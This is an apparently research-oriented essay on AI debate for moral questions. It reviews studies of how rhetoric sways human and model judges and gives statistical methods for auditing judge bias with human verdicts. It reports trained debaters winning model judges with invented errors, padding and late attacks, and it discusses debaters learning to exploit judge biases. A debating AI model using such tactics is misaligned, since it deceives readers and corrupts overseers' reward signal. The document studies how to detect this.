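Trained critics have won model judges' verdicts with harsh language, invented errors and attacks saved for the last speech. Human readers could reject such a debater by disapproving of the tactic or by giving the verdict to the other side. Only the verdict affects an outcome-based reward, and disapproval doesn't always change the verdict. A reader may find it shrill to attack a doctor for being indiscreet, but still agree that the doctor should have kept quiet. A tactic can also sway readers who never notice it.

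Nobody seems to have trained AI debaters on moral questions, so people have not seen the debates such training would produce. The available evidence comes from debates about facts and from studies in which chatbots tried to change people's moral views.

### Tactics that had already moved a model

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* is the most direct test of whether rhetoric that sways models also sways people. The researchers generated 68 debates about four detective stories. In 64 of them, one side used padding, technical jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (fixing the reader's attention on an early piece of information). The side accusing the real culprit used each tactic as often as the side accusing an innocent suspect. Six models judged every debate, and the researchers kept a manipulated version only if at least one model switched to the side using the tactic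 and none switched away from it.

The researchers then analysed verdicts from 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. The tactics shifted their verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). So people as a group did not reject rhetoric that had shifted a model's verdicts.

| Tactic | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% confidence interval |
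|---|---|---|
| Padding | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single tactic had a statistically significant effect, padding included, so the study can't settle whether people share model judges' verbosity bias.

It also can't show how well a model's reaction predicts a person's, because the researchers discarded the manipulations that affected none of the models and never showed them to people. The tactics were fairly mild, too. The researchers wrote them into the prompts instead of letting debaters discover them in training, and they told the debaters not to make up facts, so nobody saw anything like the invented quotations that a trained critic used against a weakened judge.

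### Noticing the tactic

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side had seemed biased. Only 88 of them, about 30% of those who read a manipulated debate, identified the manipulated side. Those 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

Each tactic helped both sides equally often, so a tactic with no effect would win about 50% of verdicts. The 48% figure suggests that people who noticed a tactic mostly stopped being swayed by it, but did not punish the debater for using it. That isn't enough to discourage a debater, whose overall win rate would be:

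0.30 × 0.48 + 0.70 × 0.63 = 0.585

With 30% of people still noticing, the tactic would stop helping only if those people chose the manipulated side about 20% of the time. Noticing may protect people even less than these figures suggest, because participants answered the question after their verdict, and those who had already decided against a side may have been readier to call it biased.

Speaking order had a larger apparent effect. People named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 63% of verdicts when right and 59% when wrong. However, each story kept the same speaking order in all its versions, so this compares two stories with two others. The culprits may have been easier to spot in the two stories where the side accusing them spoke first.

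If people favour the first speaker, they differ from the model judge in Carro and colleagues' moral debates, where the second speaker usually won. An attack saved for the last speech might work less well on people than on a model.

Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. This is encouraging for factual debates, but people judging whether confidentiality outweighs a partner's safety have no comparable evidence to cite.

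### When people resisted better than models

Other studies are more favourable to human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had 507 participants across five conditions. In the main debate condition, each person judged a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

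The researchers also calculated what groups of people would have decided by voting. The table compares these results with those of several model judges.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
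| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People gained more from debate than the models did, but most of the models were still right more often. The models probably knew many of the facts from training data, which left them less to learn. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not statistically significant. Gemma's was, but much of it came from the model's strong position bias.

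Voting worked better than discussion. When people talked in small groups after the debate, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). None of the voting or discussion methods significantly improved panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, which tend to make the same mistakes. Voting has a drawback on moral questions because it exaggerates the majority. If 60% of readers side with the doctor, a panel of three readers voting by majority will do so 65% of the time.

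Separate accuracy figures for human and model judges don't show whether people reject the particular arguments that fool a model. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this, because people judged arguments that had been selected for a model's approval. The debaters answered questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and GPT-4 Turbo picked the one it judged most likely to persuade.

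| Help given to the judge | Model judge's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The consultancy row is the best evidence that people reject some of the arguments that win over a model. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the model judge did little better than chance. People were right 78% of the time, so they must have resisted many false arguments of a kind that fooled the model. When people misjudged debates, it was usually because the honest debater had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

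Several features of the experiment helped the judges. A program checked every quotation against the story, and debaters had only 150 words per argument. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct. The human judges had also been trained and had to pass a selection test, which 21 of 30 did. Picking the best of 16 attempts is also much weaker optimisation than training, so people might be worse at resisting a trained debater.

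### Strong beliefs about facts

People often come to a moral debate with their minds made up. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel on factual questions. In that study, 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims about the disease after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven points in each group. Accuracy changed little with consultancy, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

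People who started with the wrong answer were harder to correct when they were more confident. Debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. Firm belief therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment, because it makes people harder to persuade whether the debater is misleading or honest.

The presence of an opposing debater mattered at least as much as people's initial confidence. When people started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% kept their answer. In debates, where someone also argued for the right answer, between 80% and 88% kept theirs, depending on how confident they had been.

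Rahman and colleagues also gave model judges the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people. These models were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Although they judged the facts more accurately, they were worse stand-ins for human judges because they did not reproduce the mistakes of the people they were imitating.

### What persuades people and what persuades models

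*Debatable Intelligence* measures approval instead of verdicts. Fifteen people rated each of 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5 as openings for their side, and 23 models rated the same speeches. Larger models mostly agreed with people about which speeches were better, but rated machine-written ones much lower than people did. Qwen 72B and people both gave speeches by human experts about 4. Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, an early and clumsy language model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

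That harshness disappeared when the machine's writing improved. Five strong judges from different model families all rated GPT-4.1's speeches above those of the human experts. The researchers had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches, so it is unknown whether people would have agreed. This gap is important because the speeches in debate training come from models at least as fluent as GPT-4.1.

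*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) studied actual changes of mind on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. The study collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. It then prompted eight models to take the role of the poster and judge, one reply at a time, whether the reply would change the poster's view.

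The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the poster's reaction 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models were easy to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which judged Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates, accepted 84% of the replies that had persuaded the poster, but also 75% of those that had not. GLM-4.7 was hard to persuade, accepting 38% and 27% respectively.

About 45% of the posts made claims about values, and the models did no better or worse on these than on claims about facts or policy. This is some of the only evidence comparing people's and models' reactions to the same arguments about values. However, each reply had to persuade only one person. Two people would often react differently to the same reply, and without knowing how often, it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch between the models and the posters comes from the models. But the models agreed with one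 another considerably more than with the posters, which suggests that they share a way of responding that differs from people's.

Chen and colleagues also compared the features that predicted success:

| Feature of the reply | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Links to other sources | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| Words that differ from the original post's | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
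| Definite words, such as "certainly" | More persuasive | No clear effect |
| Inclusive words, such as "we" | No clear effect | Less persuasive |

Length was the strongest predictor for both people and models, and slightly stronger for people. Longer replies usually contain more argument, so this doesn't prove that people reward padding, but it gives no reason to expect them to reject a long speech. They might not reject the emphatic style that one small model learned when it trained on moral arguments either, since definite wording helped with people. People also gave more weight to emotional appeals than models did, so a critic that learned to use emotive language with a model judge might persuade people even more easily.

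### Chatbots and people's moral judgments

The studies closest to moral debate involve one chatbot and no opponent. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

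| Conversation | Rating before | Rating just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot avoided moral topics | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

People's moral judgments shifted in both directions, and the changes lasted. They rated the two chatbots equally convincing. If people can change a moral judgment without finding the persuader especially convincing, asking them whether they approve of a debater's speech won't show how much it influenced them.

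The size of the changes is less certain. The persuading chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and people who give a high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if no one has argued with them. The comparison cases can't rule this out, because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

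The average ratings also stayed on the same side of the midpoint. A debate judge has to pick a side, so a shift from 7.5 to 7.0 would not change most people's verdicts. Ratings of how severely to punish the person barely changed.

Verdicts did change in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 130 people in Japan considered two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, pulling a switch diverts the trolley so that it kills one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. After giving a verdict, each person read aloud a counterargument by ChatGPT and answered again. About 32% changed sides on the switch and 37% on the footbridge.

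This is surprising because pushing the man provokes a strong emotional reaction, which psychologists expected to make people hard to persuade. People who had been less confident were more likely to change sides in the switch case, but confidence made no clear difference in the footbridge case. In both cases, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to change it.

Tamura and colleagues had no group that read a neutral text or a person's counterargument, so some participants may have changed their answers only because an experimenter asked them again. A participant could also change sides by moving just one step on the six-point scale.

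The machine author probably had little to do with these effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people, though it did not focus on moral questions. Trust in AI made no measurable difference in the trolley experiment either.

Both studies probably overstate how easily a debater could change people's moral verdicts, because neither included an opponent who argued back. In Rahman and colleagues' factual study, a lone consultant persuaded about half of the people who had correct answers to abandon them, but far fewer did so in a debate. Debaters are also open about taking sides, whereas Teng and colleagues' participants did not know that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and people often resist moral arguments when they suspect a hidden motive.

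### Whether moral conviction makes people harder to move

Models, like people, resist moral arguments. This weakens one reason to expect people to reject what wins over a model, which is that people hold moral convictions and a model judge might not. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then gave them arguments for positions at various distances from their own. The models typically moved 30% to 50% of the way towards positions at most two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards those four or more points away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted a position that far from its own in 157 attempts.

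Classic experiments found that people also accept views near their own and reject distant ones. The models did not show this pattern on a small set of factual questions, so it may be specific to moral judgment.

The starting position therefore matters a great deal. GPT-5.4 gave an answer at one end of the scale on 63% of the dilemmas. From there, the nearest answer on the opposite side is four points away, and arguments had little effect at that distance. About a third of people changed sides after reading one counterargument to their trolley verdict. The comparison is loose because the dilemmas and scales were different, but it doesn't support the idea that people's moral views are generally firmer than a model's.

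Models also differ in how strongly they stick to a verdict, so whether people are harder to sway than a model judge depends partly on the model. In the debates about Reddit conflicts, Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that having already given a verdict multiplied the odds of giving it again by 8.3 for GPT-4.1, 4.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

There is better evidence that people's moral views shift more easily in some directions than in others. In Teng and colleagues' study, a chatbot arguing for a stricter view moved people about 70% of the way to the midpoint, while one arguing for leniency moved them about 20%. The comparison is uneven because people started with mild disapproval in one case and strong disapproval in the other, and only 26 people contributed to the stricter condition. But the result fits the idea that people are readier to accept that something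 is wrong than to stop condemning it.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, found a different asymmetry. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules, such as never doing certain kinds of harm, and another that reasoned from overall consequences. Each participant discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two. The researchers then estimated separately how much each person was guided by rules and by consequences.

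In the first experiment, with 124 people, each chatbot strengthened the kind of reasoning it used. Two weeks later, the rule-based chatbot's effect had partly faded, while the consequence-based chatbot's effect had not measurably changed. People's attachment to rules therefore did not prevent arguments about consequences from influencing them.

The second experiment, with 274 people, included a group that had no chatbot. The rule-based chatbot made people rely more on rules and less on consequences than this group did. The consequence-based chatbot made people rely more on consequences, but not less on rules.

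Participants then considered 11 new policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory vaccination and restrictions on guns. The increase in rule-based reasoning was associated with less willingness to vote for each of them, while the increase in consequence-based reasoning had no consistent effect on support. Lyu and colleagues attribute the lower support to omission bias, because someone who focuses on not breaking a moral rule will see supporting any new policy as riskier than leaving things as they are. This analysis of the link between reasoning and votes is indirect, so it is weaker evidence than the change in reasoning itself.

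A model judge with a strong omission bias could teach debaters to argue that the doctor should stay silent, mostly by appealing to the rule of confidentiality. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that people become more wary of acting after hearing such arguments. Human readers would be more likely to reject the model's preferred answer when it conflicts with their firm convictions than when the model's leaning is an exaggerated version of their own, as omission bias appears to be.

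## Checking a model judge against a small sample of human verdicts

Rhetoric that misleads a model judge doesn't always mislead people, and vice versa. Trainers can't know in advance which tactics their debaters will learn, but they can show people a few hundred of the debates that the model has judged and compare the verdicts. This is affordable even when collecting 250,000 human verdicts is not.

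### The correction formula

Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining a few human verdicts with many model ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. Applied to debates, it estimates how often people would side with A if they judged every debate:

corrected share = model's average over all debates + average of (human verdict − model verdict) on the shared sample

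A verdict for A counts as 1 and a verdict for B as 0. The shared sample is the set of debates that both the model and people have judged. The second term cancels the model's average bias.

Suppose A is always the side defending inaction, and the model favours it in 62% of 10,000 debates. People also judge a random sample of 200 debates, one person for each. On those 200, the model sides with A 64% of the time and people do so 51% of the time:

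62% + (51% − 64%) = 49%

The model therefore chooses inaction about 13 points more often than people do. The corrected figure is 49% rather than 51% because the sample happened to contain slightly more debates that the model decides for A.

The 95% margin of error depends on how often the two disagree. If they disagree on 66 of the 200 debates, or a third, the variance of the difference is 0.33 − 0.13² = 0.313, and the margin is:

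1.96 × √(0.313/200 + 0.236/10,000) = 0.078

The second fraction is the variance of the model's verdicts, 0.62 × 0.38, divided by the number of debates. It is tiny, so having the model judge a million debates would hardly help.

With a margin of error of about 8 points, the sample can reveal a bias of 13 points but not one of 5. Debaters can still learn to exploit a bias that small. Suppose inaction wins 55% of evenly argued debates, and a debater chooses a side against an opponent who must argue the other. After training with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the debater would choose inaction 73% of the time. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,500 human verdicts, or 250 hours of work at ten minutes each.

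### How much the model's verdicts add

The 200 human verdicts alone give an estimate of 51%, with a margin of 6.9 points. Adding 10,000 model verdicts therefore made the estimate less precise. In this example, the basic formula helps only if the model and people disagree on fewer than about 26% of debates.

A weighted version avoids the problem by giving a poor judge less influence. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight as:

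λ = covariance of human and model verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of model verdicts)

n is the number of human verdicts, and N is the number of debates that only the model judged. In the example, λ is about 0.36.

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimates two error rates separately: how often the model agrees with people who choose A, and how often it agrees with people who choose B. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. The difference is large here:

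| Method | Estimated share for A | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 model verdicts alone | 62% | ±1.0 points |
| 200 human verdicts alone | 51% | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 49% | ±7.8 points |
| Weighted version | 50% | ±6.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 45% | ±19 points |

The model's uncorrected estimate has the smallest margin of error but is the furthest from what people decided. Chen and colleagues also show that no method can beat the weighted version in large samples when verdicts have two possible outcomes, so better estimates would require a better judge or verdicts from more people.

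Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human verdicts the combined data are worth:

effective sample = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

N is now the total number of debates, and ρ² is the squared correlation between human and model verdicts. In the example, ρ² is about 0.12, so the 200 human verdicts count as about 227. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. By that standard, the judge in the example is too poor to use even for a survey, although it would supply every reward in a training run.

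Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can match people on 85% of cases and still be biased by 15 points if all its errors favour the same side. They also prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters, so trainers should not expect to need far fewer human labels.

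ρ² can also be low for a good judge when people are divided on the moral question. Suppose half the debates split readers 60–40 in favour of A and half split them 60–40 in favour of B. A judge that predicted every split perfectly would have a ρ² of only 0.04 with individual readers' verdicts, because most of the variation in verdicts is between readers of the same debate. Even with 80–20 splits, the highest possible ρ² is 0.36. Having several people judge some of the same debates would show how much of the disagreement is between people rather than between people and the judge.

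### Auditing during training

The correction can miss a bias if trainers choose the wrong definition of side A. Suppose a model debates itself in randomly assigned roles and A is "the first copy". The model judge's and the humans' average verdicts for A will then both be about 50%, even if every debater has learned to trick the judge. A has to be defined by something a bias could favour, such as a particular moral answer, the longer speech or speaking last.

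To look for judge hacking in general, trainers can have the current debater argue against the version from the start of training. If the model judge increasingly prefers the current version and people don't, the debater is learning to please the judge. The following invented figures show what this could look like, with 200 human verdicts at each check:

| Training step | Model judge prefers current version | People prefer current version |
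|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 250 | 64% | 60% |
| 500 | 75% | 63% |
| 750 | 83% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 49% |

People's preference peaks around step 500, while the model judge's keeps rising. The drop from 63% to 57% is too small to distinguish from chance, so trainers wouldn't be confident of the decline until step 1,000. The audit takes 1,000 human verdicts, or about 167 hours, a tiny fraction of the time people would need to judge every debate.

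Each check needs new debates because the basic formula assumes that the human sample and the full set come from the same source. Suppose that before training, the model judge sided with inaction 52% of the time and people did 51% of the time, so the correction was −1 point. If the judge's figure later rises to 62%, the old correction gives 61%, while a new human sample would give 49%. This can happen even if the judge is frozen, because the debaters have moved to arguments on which its verdicts differ from people's.

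The sample also has to be random. Sending people the strangest debates is a good way to discover new tricks, but those verdicts can't go into the average as if they were typical. A random sample can miss rare tactics, though. If a tactic appears in 1% of debates, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 will contain it.

Arawjo also warns against using the same human verdicts to improve the judge and to measure its bias. Even adjusting the judge's prompt after reading where it disagreed with humans counts as tuning. The judge will then agree with humans more on those debates than on others, so the correction for its bias will be too small.

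### Tests for replacing people

Prediction-powered inference estimates a bias without deciding whether it is acceptable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one person.
2. On each item, compare how well the model and that person match the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
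3. Test whether the model does at least as well as the person, with a small allowance because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat for each person. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompting. However, the test favours judges that hide disagreement among readers. Suppose two readers side with the doctor and one with the patient, and the model sides with the doctor. When the test leaves out the patient's supporter, the model matches both remaining readers and the omitted reader matches neither. When it leaves out one of the doctor's supporters, the remaining readers are split, so the model and the omitted reader tie. A model that always gives the majority's answer therefore never scores below any of the three. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version for subjective tasks that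 takes minority opinions into account.

The original test also works best when the same people judge every item, which is demanding when the debates are long. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does not need this. It repeatedly draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, the model passes if the evidence shows that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

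Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompting method. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passes on summaries needs a separate test on moral debates. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The debates that split readers 60–40 would score about 0.04, so the test is unsuitable for the most divided dilemmas, where people would lose the most if a model replaced them.

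### Training the judge on human verdicts

Human verdicts can also be used to train the judge, as Irving and colleagues suggested and Arnesen and colleagues did in their reading experiments.

For moral questions, the judge should learn from individual verdicts instead of majority labels. If a share s of readers sides with A and the judge predicts q, the usual training loss is:

−[s × log q + (1 − s) × log(1 − q)]

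This is smallest when q = s, so a judge trained on a 55–45 split learns to predict 55%. With majority labels, s would be 1 and the judge would learn to predict near-certainty. Trainers don't need several readers for each debate, as long as the judge sees many similar debates.

Fine-tuning a judge usually takes more human verdicts than auditing it does. A less demanding option is to adjust the judge's predictions afterwards, without changing the judge itself. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as overconfidence or underconfidence on some group of cases, such as answers from the judge's own model family, and corrects many groups at once. These corrections improved the judge's predictions of which of two answers people prefer, including for groups the researchers had not specified.

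Correcting by group matters because subtracting the average bias would often leave debaters' incentives unchanged. In the first example, trainers could take 0.13 from the reward of every debater defending inaction and give it to the opponent. This would make inaction less attractive to debaters who choose their own side. But a debater with an assigned side would lose or gain the same amount whatever it wrote, so it would have as much reason to pad its arguments as before. The adjustment has to depend on length to remove that incentive.

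A judge trained on human verdicts will become outdated as the debaters change, so trainers need to retrain it in stages on new human verdicts. They should reserve some verdicts from each stage for testing the judge. With 1,000 new verdicts, for example, they might use 800 to retrain it and 200 to test it.

### Rewarding debaters with a jury's votes

Another option is to have several models judge each debate and use the share of votes as the reward. If three of five judges side with a debater, it earns 0.6. A trick that works on only one judge can change the reward by at most 0.2. Collecting eight verdicts from a single judge doesn't limit the effect in this way, because the same trick can win all eight.

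The protection depends on the jurors making different mistakes. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested 16 small models on whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. They explain the tiny gain with a formula for the variance of a jury's errors:

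(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ̄]

K is the number of jurors, ε is each juror's error rate, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With five jurors and no correlation, the variance falls to 20% of a single judge's. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 84%, and adding more jurors cannot bring it below 80%.

These judges could compare each solution with a reference answer, so the result may not carry over to ethics. But the leading models' moral reasons also overlap heavily, so a jury of these models could vote unanimously for inaction on a question that splits people 55–45.

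Giving one model several roles is unlikely to create much variety. Laddha and colleagues gave judges roles such as strict, lenient or safety-focused, and the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model varied by only 0.08 percentage points. Discussion, in which jurors criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own, never produced a better result than the strongest juror alone. Voting seems safer than discussion, as it does with human judges after a debate.

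Trainers could instead choose jurors that disagree on moral questions and use human verdicts to weight their votes. If one juror sides with inaction 90% of the time, another does so 30% of the time, and people do so 51% of the time, weights of 0.35 on the first juror and 0.65 on the second match the human average. The weighted vote might still differ from people's verdicts on a particular debate, and trainers would need to check the weights again as the debaters changed.

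### When the human verdicts are wrong

All these methods use human verdicts as the standard, so they preserve any error that people make consistently. If people put too much weight on inaction, the corrected figure of 49% will reflect that bias. Collecting more verdicts from the same kind of people would make the figure more precise but would not remove the error.

Training the debaters could make errors that the judge shares with people more common. People may judge nearly all ordinary moral questions well and still have a few blind spots. If the judge has learned those blind spots, the debaters will learn to exploit them, and an error that affects 1% of everyday cases could then affect most of the debates late in training. Agreement between the judge and people would remain high because both would be making the same mistake.

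Trainers can look for some of these errors without knowing the right answers. They can show some people a debate and others the same debate with the speeches swapped or a patient's gender changed, then compare the verdicts. They can also give people much more time to judge a few debates and see whether their verdicts differ from the quick ones. If they do, the slower verdicts are probably a better standard, though they cost more to collect.

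Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, recommend auditing the debate on a small set of labelled examples before relying on its verdicts. In their tests on code and logic problems, which involved no training, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic classified answers better than the judge did, and the judge independently checked the critic's claims. The audit tests for both conditions.

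The first test needs an answer key, which ethics lacks. *When does debate help a weak judge?* acknowledges that the areas of most concern don't have one. If human verdicts served as the key, a critic could pass the test by knowing its readers' prejudices.

The second test is more useful for moral debates because it only requires reading what the judge wrote. In one of the pairs that didn't benefit, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after hearing one side, but in only 31% after a debate. In one case, the critic pointed out that a program failed on an input of zero, but the judge rejected the objection by citing a line of code that didn't exist. A judge of the confidentiality debate could similarly accept or dismiss a claim about infection risk without checking it against the facts of the case. The test can't show whether the judge gave that risk the right weight.

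### Whose verdicts to collect

Choosing different people for the human sample can change the result as much as the correction does. Suppose 70% of doctors and 40% of patients would side with confidentiality. A sample with equal numbers of each gives 55%, while a sample that is 80% patients gives 46%. Both figures are statistically correct, but they reflect different choices about whose judgment should count.

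A judge can also match the whole sample while misrepresenting a smaller group within it. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running their test separately for each group the judge is supposed to represent. This requires many more human verdicts. If a group makes up 10% of a 200-person sample, its 20 verdicts give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Matching the full sample's precision for each of five groups would take 1,000 verdicts at every check.

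The easiest people to recruit are often online workers from a few countries, and their majority view could easily become the standard for a model used everywhere. For a model that advises the public, a random sample of the public is easier to defend, with extra verdicts from the people the decisions affect most. In the confidentiality case, those would include patients and their partners as well as doctors. Trainers should choose the groups and their weights before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise, they could make a biased judge look accurate by choosing people who agree with it.
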